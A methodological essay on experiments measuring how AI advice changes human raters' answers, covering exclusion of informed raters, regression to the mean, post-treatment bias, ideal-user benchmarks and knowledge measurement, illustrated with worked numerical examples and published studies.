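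If the share of informed people in the target population is unknown, a researcher can report how the average depends on that share. In the example, the average is 20 − 15*s* points, where *s* is the informed share, so readers can put in their own estimate.

Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give conditions for applying a study's results to a target population. Researchers must have measured every characteristic that changes the effect and differs between the sample and the target. If the sample's uninformed raters also trust AI more than uninformed people in the target population do, weighting by knowledge alone will give the wrong answer. Every relevant kind of person in the target must also have had some chance of being in the study. A study that excluded all informed raters can't recover the 11-point average by reweighting, because it has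 no informed raters to weight.

These conditions are demanding, and some researchers don't expect to meet them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that such a study probably can't draw participants from a truly representative population, and aims instead to understand how AI helps and how different people interact with it. This is reasonable, but it makes results for separate groups more useful than a single average, since readers may care about a different mix of people.

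### Comparing raters with an ideal user

Defining a target also means deciding what counts as a good response. Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal user who sees the question, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each is right in similar cases. The ideal user picks the answer more likely to be right. This comparison requires recording the person's answer before they see the AI's.

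The framework uses four scores:

- The baseline is what someone would score by always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better overall.
- The benchmark is the ideal user's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI as often as the real person does when the two disagree.
- The last is the real person's score.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers.

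Suppose a rater and an AI each answer 100 two-option questions about food. They give the same answer on 60, of which 54 are right, and different answers on the other 40.

| Questions on which they disagree | Rater right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 about familiar foods | 16 | 4 |
| 20 about unfamiliar foods | 4 | 16 |

The rater and the AI would each score 74 alone, so the baseline is 74. The ideal user keeps the rater's answers on familiar foods and takes the AI's on unfamiliar ones, for a benchmark of 54 + 16 + 16 = 86.

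Now suppose the rater follows the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, 15 of each kind, and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones within each kind. The rater still scores 74 on average. An ideal user who had to follow the AI 30 times would do so on all 20 questions about unfamiliar foods and only 10 about familiar ones, and would score 80. Of the possible 12-point gain, the rater therefore misses 6 points by relying on the AI too often and 6 by relying on it for the wrong questions.

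Another rater with the same initial answers might follow the AI on 20 disagreements, 10 of each kind. This rater also scores 74 on average, but relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal user does, so all 12 points are discrimination loss. Telling this rater to trust the AI less would not help, but pointing out that the AI is weak on familiar foods might.

Some published results looked different when Guo and colleagues applied the method to the data. Bansal and colleagues had tested people on law school admission questions with AI advice and suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of their shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was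 so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from the participants' answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

The ideal user needs to know how confident raters are, as well as what they answered. In the simple model from the first section, with 30% of raters informed and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the raters score 82.5% with the AI's help. An ideal user who saw only the answers could not tell knowledge from lucky guesses. The AI would be right in most disagreements, so the ideal user would always follow it and score 75%. The real raters would beat this supposed upper limit because they know when they know the answer. If the researcher also recorded their confidence, the benchmark would rise to 82.5% and the raters would have no loss. They would have made the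 best possible use of the AI given what they knew, but without examining any of its advice.

The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where a rater can settle on a number between the two.

### When researchers can call a response biased

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers should judge people by the best decision they could have made with the information available, not by how things turned out. Taking an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain is sensible even if the day stays dry. By this standard, researchers can call behaviour biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in principle. That information usually includes how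 often the AI is right, how common each outcome is, and how the researchers will score the answers.

Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights, with an AI predicting delays. Participants lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that isn't. They learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. They also see a confidence score, but its description is too vague for them to work out the chance of a delay. The researchers find that people who see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

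Without the delay rate, participants can't tell whether they should turn down a flight that the AI predicts will be delayed. Suppose the AI is right for 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a prediction of delay is right 80% of the time, and the participant should turn the flight down. If only 10 in 100 are delayed, the AI will correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 punctual flights. A prediction of delay is then right only 31% of the time (8 in 26), and the participant should book anyway.

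Hullman and colleagues argue that if participants have to fill in missing information from their own experience, the study also tests how well their beliefs match the data the researchers happened to choose. A frequent flyer who uses a badly run airport might overestimate delays in the study's flights and look biased, while a novice who guessed the right rate would look rational. Hullman and colleagues recommend Guo and colleagues' solution of recording people's own predictions and making them part of the decision problem.

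Few studies have met this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and judged that their framework applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. Only 7 consistently rewarded participants by the same scoring rule they used to judge answers.

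People outside the laboratory rarely know an AI's accuracy or the relevant base rates. Hullman and colleagues say that researchers can still study how people behave without this information, but should describe the behaviour and not call it faulty. Their standard also allows causal claims from randomised comparisons. A researcher who finds that people are more accurate with an AI than without it can say that the AI caused the improvement, but not that those without it were deciding badly. Similarly, an oversight researcher can report that debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy without having told judges how often the AI would mislead them, but would need to have told them this to claim that they trusted the AI too much.

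### Averages that hide large effects

The main objection to keeping every rater is that informed raters dilute the average, which can hide a large effect on everyone else. If 10% of raters are uninformed and an argument moves only them, by 20 points, the average effect is 2 points.

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, make this point with sets of graphs that all show the same average effect. In one graph, everyone responds equally. In another, most people don't respond and a few respond strongly. They also describe a doctor who planned a drug trial with 126 patients, expecting the drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. That could mean the drug saved a quarter of the patients and made no difference to the rest, who would have lived or died anyway. The average would then depend heavily on which patients joined the trial.

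Gelman and colleagues see nothing wrong with restricting an experiment to people who are likely to respond strongly, because this makes an effect easier to detect. But they warn that an average effect "depends on who is being averaged over", so it is not a general fact about the treatment. A researcher who cares only about uninformed people can reasonably recruit only them, as long as the researcher doesn't present the result as the effect on everyone.

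Researchers who care about more than one group can best answer the objection by keeping everyone and reporting each group's effect alongside the average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the groups in advance, so that nobody can search the data afterwards for a group with a striking result. Researchers also need to recruit enough people in each group. With 500 informed and 500 uninformed raters, reweighting to the target in the earlier example would give an average about as precise as one from 960 raters recruited in the target's proportions. The study would also have 500 uninformed raters for estimating the 20-point effect.

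## What dropping informed raters does to an estimate

Researchers who want to know how AI affects uninformed people often remove informed raters from the data. The effect on the estimate depends mainly on when they choose whom to remove. If they choose before raters see the AI's output, the estimate is valid but applies only to the raters who remain, whereas choosing afterwards can make it too high or too low. Some common measures of reliance also exclude informed raters without the researchers deciding to.

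### Screening raters before the experiment

Suppose 30% of raters know the answer and ignore the AI's advice, and the advice raises the accuracy of the other 70% by 20 percentage points. The average effect across all raters is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. A researcher who first screens out the informed raters with a test can expect to find an effect of 20 points.

The 20-point effect is easier to detect, even with fewer raters. Screening multiplies the effect by 1/0.7 and, because it removes 30% of the sample, multiplies the standard error by 1/√0.7. The test statistic is the effect divided by its standard error, so it grows by a factor of

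(1/0.7) / (1/√0.7) = 1/√0.7 ≈ 1.2

If scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level changes as follows.

| Design | Raters | Expected effect | Standard error | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 200 | 14 points | 7.1 | 51% |
| Screen out 60 informed raters | 140 | 20 points | 8.5 | 66% |
| Screen them out and recruit 60 replacements | 200 | 20 points | 7.1 | 81% |

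This assumes that scores vary as much among uninformed raters as in the whole sample. In a test of accuracy, uninformed raters' scores usually vary more than that, because informed raters are nearly always right. If advice raises the uninformed raters' accuracy from 50% to 70% and informed raters are always right, dropping the informed raters increases the test statistic by about 11%, instead of the 20% expected if scores varied equally.

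In that case, a researcher who has measured knowledge can get the same improvement without removing anyone by blocking on knowledge or adjusting for it afterwards. Informed raters who are always right add no random error, so the 14-point average becomes as easy to detect as the 20-point effect. Screening still saves the cost of running informed raters through the task.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, accept exclusions that researchers make before treatment. Their reasoning about attention tests also applies to knowledge tests. Screening changes which people the result describes, but the comparison between arms remains valid because only the people who remain are randomly assigned.

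A crude test of prior knowledge can lose most of the benefit of dropping informed raters. If a researcher screens with a single two-option question, 30 of every 100 people will know the answer and another 35 will guess it correctly. Keeping only the 35 who answered wrongly removes every informed rater, but also half of the uninformed ones. At equal variance, the test statistic is 15% lower than if the researcher had kept everyone.

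### Wrong answers that improve without help

Many studies have no separate knowledge test, so the obvious way to identify uninformed raters is by their wrong first answers. Selecting raters this way creates a problem if researchers then measure how much those raters improved.

Cor and Sood, in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, give a simple model of how people answer the same question twice. People who know the answer are always right, and the rest guess each time. If 30 of 100 raters know the answer to a two-option question, and the AI has no effect on their answers, the expected results are as follows.

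| First answer | Raters | Know the answer | Right the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35 | 0 | 17.5 (50%) |
| Right | 65 | 30 | 47.5 (73%) |
| All | 100 | 30 | 65 (65%) |

Accuracy rises from 0% to 50% among raters who started out wrong and falls from 100% to 73% among raters who started out right. Overall accuracy stays at 65%. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to score nearer the average when tested again. A researcher who dropped everyone whose first answer was right would see a 50-point improvement and might credit the AI with it.

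A control group selected in the same way solves this. If the AI's advice brings uninformed raters to 70%, those who started out wrong will improve by 70 points with the AI and by 50 without it. The 20-point difference is the true effect. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes this comparison as the conventional check for regression to the mean. In the hospital trial it analyses, the link between a hospital's starting point and its later improvement looked different in the control hospitals, which made regression to the mean an unlikely explanation.

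Regression to the mean also affects numerical scores, so Yu and colleagues had to measure radiologists' skill on one set of cases and their gain from AI on another.

Many real people remember their first answer and repeat it instead of guessing again, so the changes in the table are larger than they would be in most studies. It is hard to say how much larger without a group that answers twice and hears nothing in between.

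### Judges who changed their minds when the AI agreed with them

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Their AI consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so in about half of the sessions it argued for what the judge already believed. Some judges dropped their own answer after hearing three rounds of argument for it, although they had little obvious reason to.

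| Judge's first answer, which the consultant supported | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 0% | 18.9% | 17 |
| Right | 135 | 100% | 89.6% | 14 |

Guessing is a simpler explanation for the first row, which on its own could suggest that arguing for a false claim helps people see that it is false. In Cor and Sood's model, when nothing influences raters, equal numbers move from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The difference between the judges' 17 and 14 switches is well within what chance would produce.

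The model also fits the size of the changes if most people repeat their first guess. These judges were right 60% of the time at first, as expected if 20% knew the answer and the rest guessed. If about a third of the guessers guessed again, there would be 15 or 16 switches in each direction. The percentages in the table differ mainly because fewer judges started out wrong than right, so a similar number of switches is a larger share of those who started out wrong.

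Other explanations are possible. The consultant could cite misinformation to support false answers, so a judge with a false belief may have noticed how poor the evidence for it was. The judges also spent about 11 minutes on each session and had to write a comment in every round, so some may have remembered a relevant fact or thought of an objection.

Distrust of the AI is another possible explanation. Sceptical judges abandoned 13 of the 47 wrong answers the consultant supported, while mainstream judges abandoned only 4 of 43. The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so there is no sign that the sceptics were guessing more. Perhaps some of them became suspicious of a position because an AI defended it. But a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and it is one of many comparisons a reader could make in these data.

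Guessing is probably the best single explanation, because it accounts for the switches in both directions.

Cases where the consultant agreed with the judge are still useful for comparison. Among judges who started out wrong, 74.7% ended up right when the consultant disagreed with them, compared with 18.9% when the consultant agreed. Some of the 74.7% would have switched anyway. Since the consultant's position was random, the gap of about 56 points is a fairer measure. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally because both started out wrong. However, the gap measures the effect of hearing a case for the truth instead of a case for the falsehood, not the effect of having a consultant instead of none.

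### Asking afterwards who already knew

People whom the AI has just helped may sincerely believe that they knew the answer all along. This is a problem if a researcher waits until the end of the study to ask participants whether they already knew the answer, and drops those who say yes.

Suppose each arm of an experiment has 100 raters, 30 of whom already know the answer. Of the 70 uninformed raters in each arm, 35 are right without the AI and 49 are right with it, so the true effect on them is 20 points. At the end, the researcher drops everyone who says they already knew the answer, which includes all the informed raters. But if 14 of the 49 uninformed raters who were right with the AI's help also say they knew, the AI arm is left with 56 raters, of whom 35 are right. Accuracy in that arm is then 62.5%, compared with 50% without the AI, so the apparent effect is 12.5 points.

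Lucky guessers in the control arm may also say that they knew, which pushes the estimate the other way.

| Uninformed raters wrongly dropped | Right without AI | Right with AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 70 (50%) | 49 of 70 (70%) | 20 points |
| 14 from the AI arm | 35 of 70 (50%) | 35 of 56 (62.5%) | 12.5 points |
| 14 from each arm | 21 of 56 (37.5%) | 35 of 56 (62.5%) | 25 points |
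| 14 from the control arm | 21 of 56 (37.5%) | 49 of 70 (70%) | 32.5 points |

Dropping the same number of raters from each arm can still bias the estimate. The 14 raters dropped from each arm gave 40% of the uninformed raters' right answers in the control arm but only 29% in the AI arm, so the estimate is 5 points too high.

Dropping informed raters can introduce post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select people by, or adjust for, something the treatment may have changed. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable at the start. If the AI affects who stays in the analysis, those who remain are no longer comparable across arms and may differ in ways nobody measured.

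Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres showed how severe this can be in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (2018). They gave 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, then a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants were Democrats, and the added information lowered average support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

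The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to Eid politically, which they measured partly with a question asked after the biography. The endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among those who felt close and lower it by 0.46 among the rest. Both estimates were biased, although they were highly significant.

The endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative, so different people felt close to the judge in each group. On a scale from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative), those who felt close rated themselves 3.7 on average without the endorsement and 4.6 with it. The comparison was therefore partly between moderates and conservatives. Likewise, in a study of AI advice, the advice will have failed to help a disproportionate number of the people who still say at the end that they hadn't known the answer.

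Such mistakes are common. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental articles that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. They found that 35 (46.7%) selected on or adjusted for a variable the treatment could have affected. In nine of those, the article's own results showed that the treatment had affected it. These figures come from political science and are more than a decade old, so they don't show how often AI researchers make the same mistake.

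Putting an end-of-study knowledge score into a regression doesn't avoid the bias. Montgomery and colleagues show that adjusting for such a variable gives a weighted mixture of the biases from analysing each subgroup separately. The same problem arises when researchers compare experts with novices using self-ratings from the end of a study, because people whom the AI has just contradicted may rate their own knowledge lower than they would have beforehand. It is safer to ask about years of practice afterwards, since advice on a few questions can't change them.

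### Equal exclusions can still hide different people

A researcher might try to show that an exclusion is harmless by checking that it removed similar numbers of participants from each arm. Aronow and colleagues tested this check by repeating a survey experiment on attitudes to nuclear weapons. Participants read an article about a planned strike on a terrorist laboratory, with different figures for how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. The original researchers had asked participants what the article said about the weapons' effectiveness and dropped everyone who answered wrongly.

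The new version kept all 2,733 participants. Similar shares failed the question in both cases: 6.4% when the two weapons were equally effective and 7.5% when nuclear weapons were twice as effective. But women made up 25% of those who failed in the first case and 64% in the second.

Exclusion also changed the results. Some participants had read that nuclear weapons had a 90% chance of success and conventional ones 70%. The researchers considered this a moderate advantage, so the participants who called it large failed the question. The original study, which excluded them, found a clear difference in support for a nuclear strike between this group and the one where conventional weapons had only a 45% chance. With everyone included, support was about the same in both groups. This strengthened the study's main conclusion, that many people would accept a nuclear strike if it worked better.

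Researchers who have already dropped people after treatment can sometimes calculate how wrong their estimate might be. Aronow and colleagues give formulas for the range of possible effects among people who would have stayed in the analysis whichever arm they were assigned to. In the earlier example, the researcher keeps 70 of 100 raters in the control arm and 56 of 100 in the AI arm. As few as 26 in every 100 raters may belong to this group, and the data don't show which ones. Depending on who they are, the effect on them could be anywhere from −81 to +100 points.

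The range narrows to between 0 and 25 points if we assume the AI can make people more likely to say they already knew, but never less likely. That is still too wide to tell a useless AI from a very helpful one. Aronow and colleagues recommend focusing on the effect across everyone the researchers assigned, which doesn't require guessing who would have stayed.

### Exclusions built into the measures

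The weight of advice can't be calculated for initial answers that already match the advice, but on numerical questions there are usually few of them. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports losing 0.67% of its values this way, and *Belief Revision and Delusions* reports losing 2.3%, in almost equal shares from patients with schizophrenia and the control group.

These answers can come from an unusual set of people, though. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries and showed them figures described as other participants' answers. The figures were correct on all but one question, so the 16 answers that the researchers had to discard for matching the advice were the ones people had got exactly right.

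Some researchers also discard initial answers that are close to the advice, because dividing by a tiny gap can produce extreme ratios. In one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) keeps only rounds where the advice was at least five units from the initial judgment. Its main estimate keeps every round but, in effect, weights each by the square of the gap.

An example with two raters shows how much such choices matter when the advice is good. An informed rater starts 4 units from the advice and doesn't move, so their weight of advice is 0. An uninformed rater starts 20 units away and moves 10 units closer, so theirs is 0.5. The simple average is 0.25. Dropping raters who start less than 5 units from the advice raises it to 0.5. Weighting raters by the square of their starting distance gives 0.48, because the uninformed rater counts 25 times as much as the informed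 one. Both alternatives are defensible, but they mostly describe people whose first estimates were far from the advice.

Measures for questions with right and wrong answers exclude far more. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 10 of 22 studies used relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right. Nine used relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. Five used accuracy with initial disagreement, which He and colleagues define as the share of final answers that are right among cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. All three measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's.

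The simple model from the first section shows which raters this removes. Suppose 30% of raters know the answers to two-option questions, the rest guess, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Out of 2,000 answers, each measure would count the following.

| Measure | Answers counted | From informed raters | Informed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 850 | 150 | 18% |
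| Relative AI reliance | 525 | 0 | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 325 | 150 | 46% |

Relative AI reliance excludes every informed rater, while relative self-reliance gives informed raters more weight than their share of the sample. If a study reports that people resist wrong advice better than they accept right advice, part of the difference may come from comparing better-informed answers with less-informed ones.

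Comparisons between experts and novices have a further problem, because the two groups initially get different questions right. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones. When it contradicts a correct first answer, experts and novices alike keep their answer 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones.

| Raters | Right at first, easy | Right at first, hard | Right answers kept | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
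|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 2 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 25% |
| Experts | 20 | 16 | 26 of 36 | 72% | 65% |

The experts appear more easily misled, although they respond to the AI exactly as novices do on each kind of question. Their score is lower because they also know answers to hard questions, and both groups find those answers difficult to defend. It would be fairer to compare the groups separately on easy and hard questions, or to weight both groups' results to the same mix of questions.

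Chen and colleagues avoided this selection in their study of tutors and online participants by counting every question on which the AI was wrong. They defined over-reliance as the share of those questions that people also got wrong. This leaves nobody out, but it also counts errors people made because they didn't know the answer. By this measure, even tutors who had no AI suggestions were over-reliant 52% of the time.

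### Dropping answers or dropping people

Raters often know the answers to some questions in a study but not others. A researcher can drop only their responses to the questions they knew the answers to, or drop those raters entirely.

Excluding every rater who knows any of the answers can remove most of a sample. If a study asks 10 unrelated questions and each rater has a 20% chance of knowing each answer, only about 11% of raters will remain, and they will probably be unusual in other ways. Dropping only the responses to questions a rater already knew the answer to would keep about 80% of the data.

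Dropping answers that raters already knew gives less-informed people more influence on the estimate. Suppose one rater knows the answers to 8 of 10 questions and moves 10 points towards the AI on each of the other 2, while another knows only 2 and moves 20 points on each of the other 8. The average across the 10 remaining answers is 18 points. Averaging within each person first, then across the two people, gives 15. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses the second method to summarize weight of advice. Either can be correct, depending on whether the researcher wants to describe a typical answer or a typical person.

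Lage and colleagues dropped data in two ways in their experiments on explanations of aliens' preferences. They excluded people who failed practice questions, which they acknowledge may have raised overall accuracy. This shouldn't have biased their comparison of short and long explanations much, because each person who passed saw both. They also counted only right answers when they measured how long people took. That could bias the comparison, because an explanation can affect whether people answer correctly as well as how quickly. If a difficult explanation leads the slowest readers to answer wrongly, their times are left out, and the explanation seems to slow people down less than it really does.

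On one question, Trouche and colleagues gave participants a false reminder of their own earlier answer and presented their real answer as someone else's. At the end, 23% of participants said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis of every question. About two-thirds of those people couldn't say which country had been involved, so some may not have actually noticed.

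This experiment had no separate control group, so the exclusion could not have unbalanced a comparison between groups. But it may have removed some of the best-informed participants, because the altered question was about Brazil, and a person who knew roughly how long Brazilians live would have been more likely to notice a false answer. Trouche and colleagues accept that those who noticed were plausibly more attentive, but argue that the remaining three-quarters are not an especially unusual group.

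### Which exclusions researchers can defend

Dropping informed raters is reasonable when a study is about uninformed people and the researchers measured knowledge before anyone saw the AI's output. A test with separate questions is best, but raters' first answers to the study's own questions also work if the researchers apply the same selection rule to a control group. Dropping people because of what they say or do after seeing the AI's output is much harder to justify. Researchers who believe they must do this should report the result as a secondary analysis and keep the average across all raters as the main one.

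Blackwell et al. point out that asking people questions before a treatment can change how they respond to it, while asking afterwards risks post-treatment bias. Researchers can reduce the first risk by asking some time before the experiment, but no analysis reliably removes the second.

Even a valid exclusion leaves researchers with choices, such as how many right answers make someone informed. A researcher who tried five cut-offs and reported the best result could have up to a 23% chance of finding a significant effect where none exists, instead of 5%. The real figure would be lower because the five samples would overlap, but it would still be too high. Readers can judge an exclusion if the report gives:

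- the exact rule, and a preregistration (a dated public plan) showing that the researchers chose it before they saw the results;
- when they measured knowledge, relative to random assignment and to the AI's output;
- how many people and how many answers they dropped from each arm, and why;
- the results with and without the exclusions.

The number dropped from each arm is easy to report, but it is sometimes missing. Aronow and colleagues couldn't calculate the range of possible effects for the original nuclear weapons study because they had no figures for how many people it dropped. Rahman and colleagues report removing incomplete and unusually short sessions, but they don't give the number in their description of the filtering.

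In the example with 100 raters in each arm, readers could have spotted the problem from these details. The researcher dropped 30 people from the control arm and 44 from the AI arm, a sign that the AI had changed who claimed to know the answer. The effect also fell from 14 points with everyone included to 12.5 after the exclusions, although removing people whom the AI couldn't affect should have made it larger.

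## Whether knowledge can be measured accurately without changing behaviour

Blocking on knowledge, reweighting, comparing experts with novices and dropping informed raters all require researchers to measure what raters know. The measurement can be inaccurate, for example when a lucky guesser is counted as informed. It can also change how raters respond to the AI, in which case the findings apply to people who have just taken a test. Avoiding one problem can make the other worse. Asking raters the study's own questions in advance gives the most direct evidence of what they know, but is also the most likely to change how they respond.

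### Self-ratings and years of experience

The easiest method is to ask people how familiar they are with a subject. Their answers reflect both knowledge and confidence, which may affect reliance differently. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less.

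An experiment by He and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate overconfidence. Participants answered each of six logical reasoning questions twice, before and after seeing AI advice, which was right on four of the six. They then estimated how many of their final answers were right, and 101 of the 249 participants overestimated the number.

| Participants' estimate of their score | Too high | Accurate | Too low |
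|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 45% | 61% | 72% |
| Disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 27% | 41% | 67% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate their own ability rely on AI too little. But participants estimated their scores after receiving the AI's advice, so their reliance on it could affect whether they were classed as overestimators or underestimators. Suppose two people each get two of the six questions right alone, and both later estimate that they got three right. One accepts good advice on two questions, ends with four right and counts as an underestimator. The other rejects the same advice, stays at two and counts as an overestimator, even though the two people differed only in reliance.

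The last row of the table also fits poorly with the idea that overconfidence makes people stubborn. Stubborn people would keep more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but the overestimators kept fewer. This suggests that the group included many people who chose badly whether the AI was right or wrong. The figure is rough, though, because each participant saw only two questions with wrong advice.

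Some participants then took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. On six further questions, the overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, while the underestimators' fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have given the underestimators the illusion that they were better than the AI. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and across all participants the tutorial did not significantly change accuracy on the second set of questions (p = 0.12). Asking people to estimate their score on separate questions before they received any advice would be a better test of overconfidence.

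Years of experience are also a weak measure of knowledge. The more experienced dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study were hardly more accurate than the less experienced ones, but they trusted the AI less. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar difference among child welfare caseworkers. Less experienced workers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior workers tended to investigate further. Experience may therefore be a better measure of work habits than of knowledge.

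### How often a short quiz is wrong

A quiz tests knowledge directly, but people can pass a short one by guessing. Suppose a researcher asks three questions and counts anyone with at least two right answers as informed. If each question has two options, a rater who knows nothing and guesses has a 1/8 chance of getting all three right and a 3/8 chance of getting exactly two, and so passes half the time. With four options per question, those chances fall to 1/64 and 9/64, and the rater passes about 16% of the time.

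If 30 of 100 raters know the subject well enough to always pass and the other 70 know nothing, an average of 65 people will pass the two-option quiz, 35 of them by guessing. With four options, an average of 41 will pass, 11 of them by guessing.

Experts don't know everything, so a quiz can also fail people it should pass. The table gives the chances of passing for someone who knows nothing and for someone who knows 60% of the answers in a field and guesses the rest.

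| Quiz | Pass mark | Knows nothing, passes | Knows 60%, passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 questions, two options | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 questions, four options | 2 | 16% | 78% |
| 10 questions, two options | 7 | 17% | 88% |
| 10 questions, four options | 6 | 2% | 85% |

Adding answer options to a three-question quiz lets fewer guessers pass but fails more experts. A ten-question quiz with four options per question does much better on both counts, but it takes longer and gives raters more time to work out what the study is about.

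Even someone who passes a long nutrition quiz may still not know how many calories an orange has.

### What a first answer reveals

Asking the study's own question avoids that problem, but guessing remains. For a group, researchers can correct for it. If each question has *m* options, a share *p* of first answers is right, and people who don't know choose at random, the share who know is

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

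If 65% of raters answer a two-option question correctly, the estimated share who know the answer, *k*, is 0.3. This estimate doesn't identify which raters know it. When 30 of 100 raters know the answer and the rest guess, 46% of correct first answers come from knowledge with two options, and 63% with four.

The correction fails when people hold false beliefs instead of guessing. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, 41.3% of judges initially chose the correct statement out of two. The formula gives *k* = −0.17, but a share of people can't be negative. Some judges may well have known the answer, but the formula can't show how many because too many others were confidently wrong. Recording confidence can distinguish a firm false belief from a guess.

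### Answers from a search engine or a chatbot

Quizzes and first answers are useful only if people answer from memory. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit, 2016) found that about 7% of one group of online crowd workers admitted to looking up answers, compared with 24% to 41% in some student samples. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) cite randomised comparisons in which people scored higher on factual questions online than in other kinds of survey, which suggests that the admissions are true.

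Looking up quiz answers makes informed and uninformed raters seem more alike than they are. Suppose 30 of 100 raters are informed and unaffected by the AI's advice, while the advice raises the accuracy of the other 70 by 20 percentage points. If 14 of those 70 look up answers in the quiz but not in the main task, 44 raters will seem informed, and the advice will appear to raise informed raters' accuracy by about 6 points instead of zero.

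Chatbots have made it easier for participants to look things up, and they can also do the main task. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) warn in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* that some paid participants use generative AI and other automated tools to finish surveys as quickly as possible. In a study of AI advice, this could give the control group the help it is supposed to lack. Suppose uninformed people are right 50% of the time alone and 70% with advice. If a quarter of the control group secretly consults an equally good AI, the control group will score 55%, and the measured effect will be 15 points instead of 20.

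The problem is worse if a program completes the whole survey, because the researcher is then measuring how one AI responds to another. The program might answer every quiz question correctly and look like an ideal informed rater.

Common quality checks are a poor defence against participants who use a language model to answer. He and colleagues placed instructions such as "select answer B" inside their reasoning problems, and excluded 65 of 314 recruits for failing at least one check. Jordan and colleagues excluded about 12% of respondents from the survey company Lucid for failing at least two of six checks, but only about 1% of those from Prolific. These checks catch careless people, but a language model can easily follow an instruction to select answer B, so passing gives little evidence that a person did the work.

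Supervising participants in a laboratory is a safer way to prevent them from getting outside help. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, banned participants' phones and tablets and disabled internet access on the laboratory's computers. The University of Osaka students who took part in 2023 and 2024 used ChatGPT 1.7 days a week on average, and those who took part in 2025 used it considerably more, according to a 2026 revision of the paper. An honest participant may by now find it odd to answer a hard question without a chatbot, so instructions need to say clearly whether chatbots are allowed. Laboratory studies allow this control but have smaller samples, as Fu and Hanaki acknowledge.

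### How a first answer can interfere

A rater who has written that an orange has 150 calories may respond differently to an AI's estimate of 70 than one who has written nothing. Writing an answer can commit the rater to it, if they are reluctant to look inconsistent. The answer can also act as an anchor, a starting number from which people adjust too little. Either would reduce the effect of the advice.

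Trying to answer the question could also bring relevant facts to mind, or make the rater realise how little they know and become more willing to listen. If the question leads the rater to guess that the researcher is studying persuasion, they may resist the AI, or move towards its answer to be helpful. Researchers therefore can't assume that asking first always makes people more stubborn.

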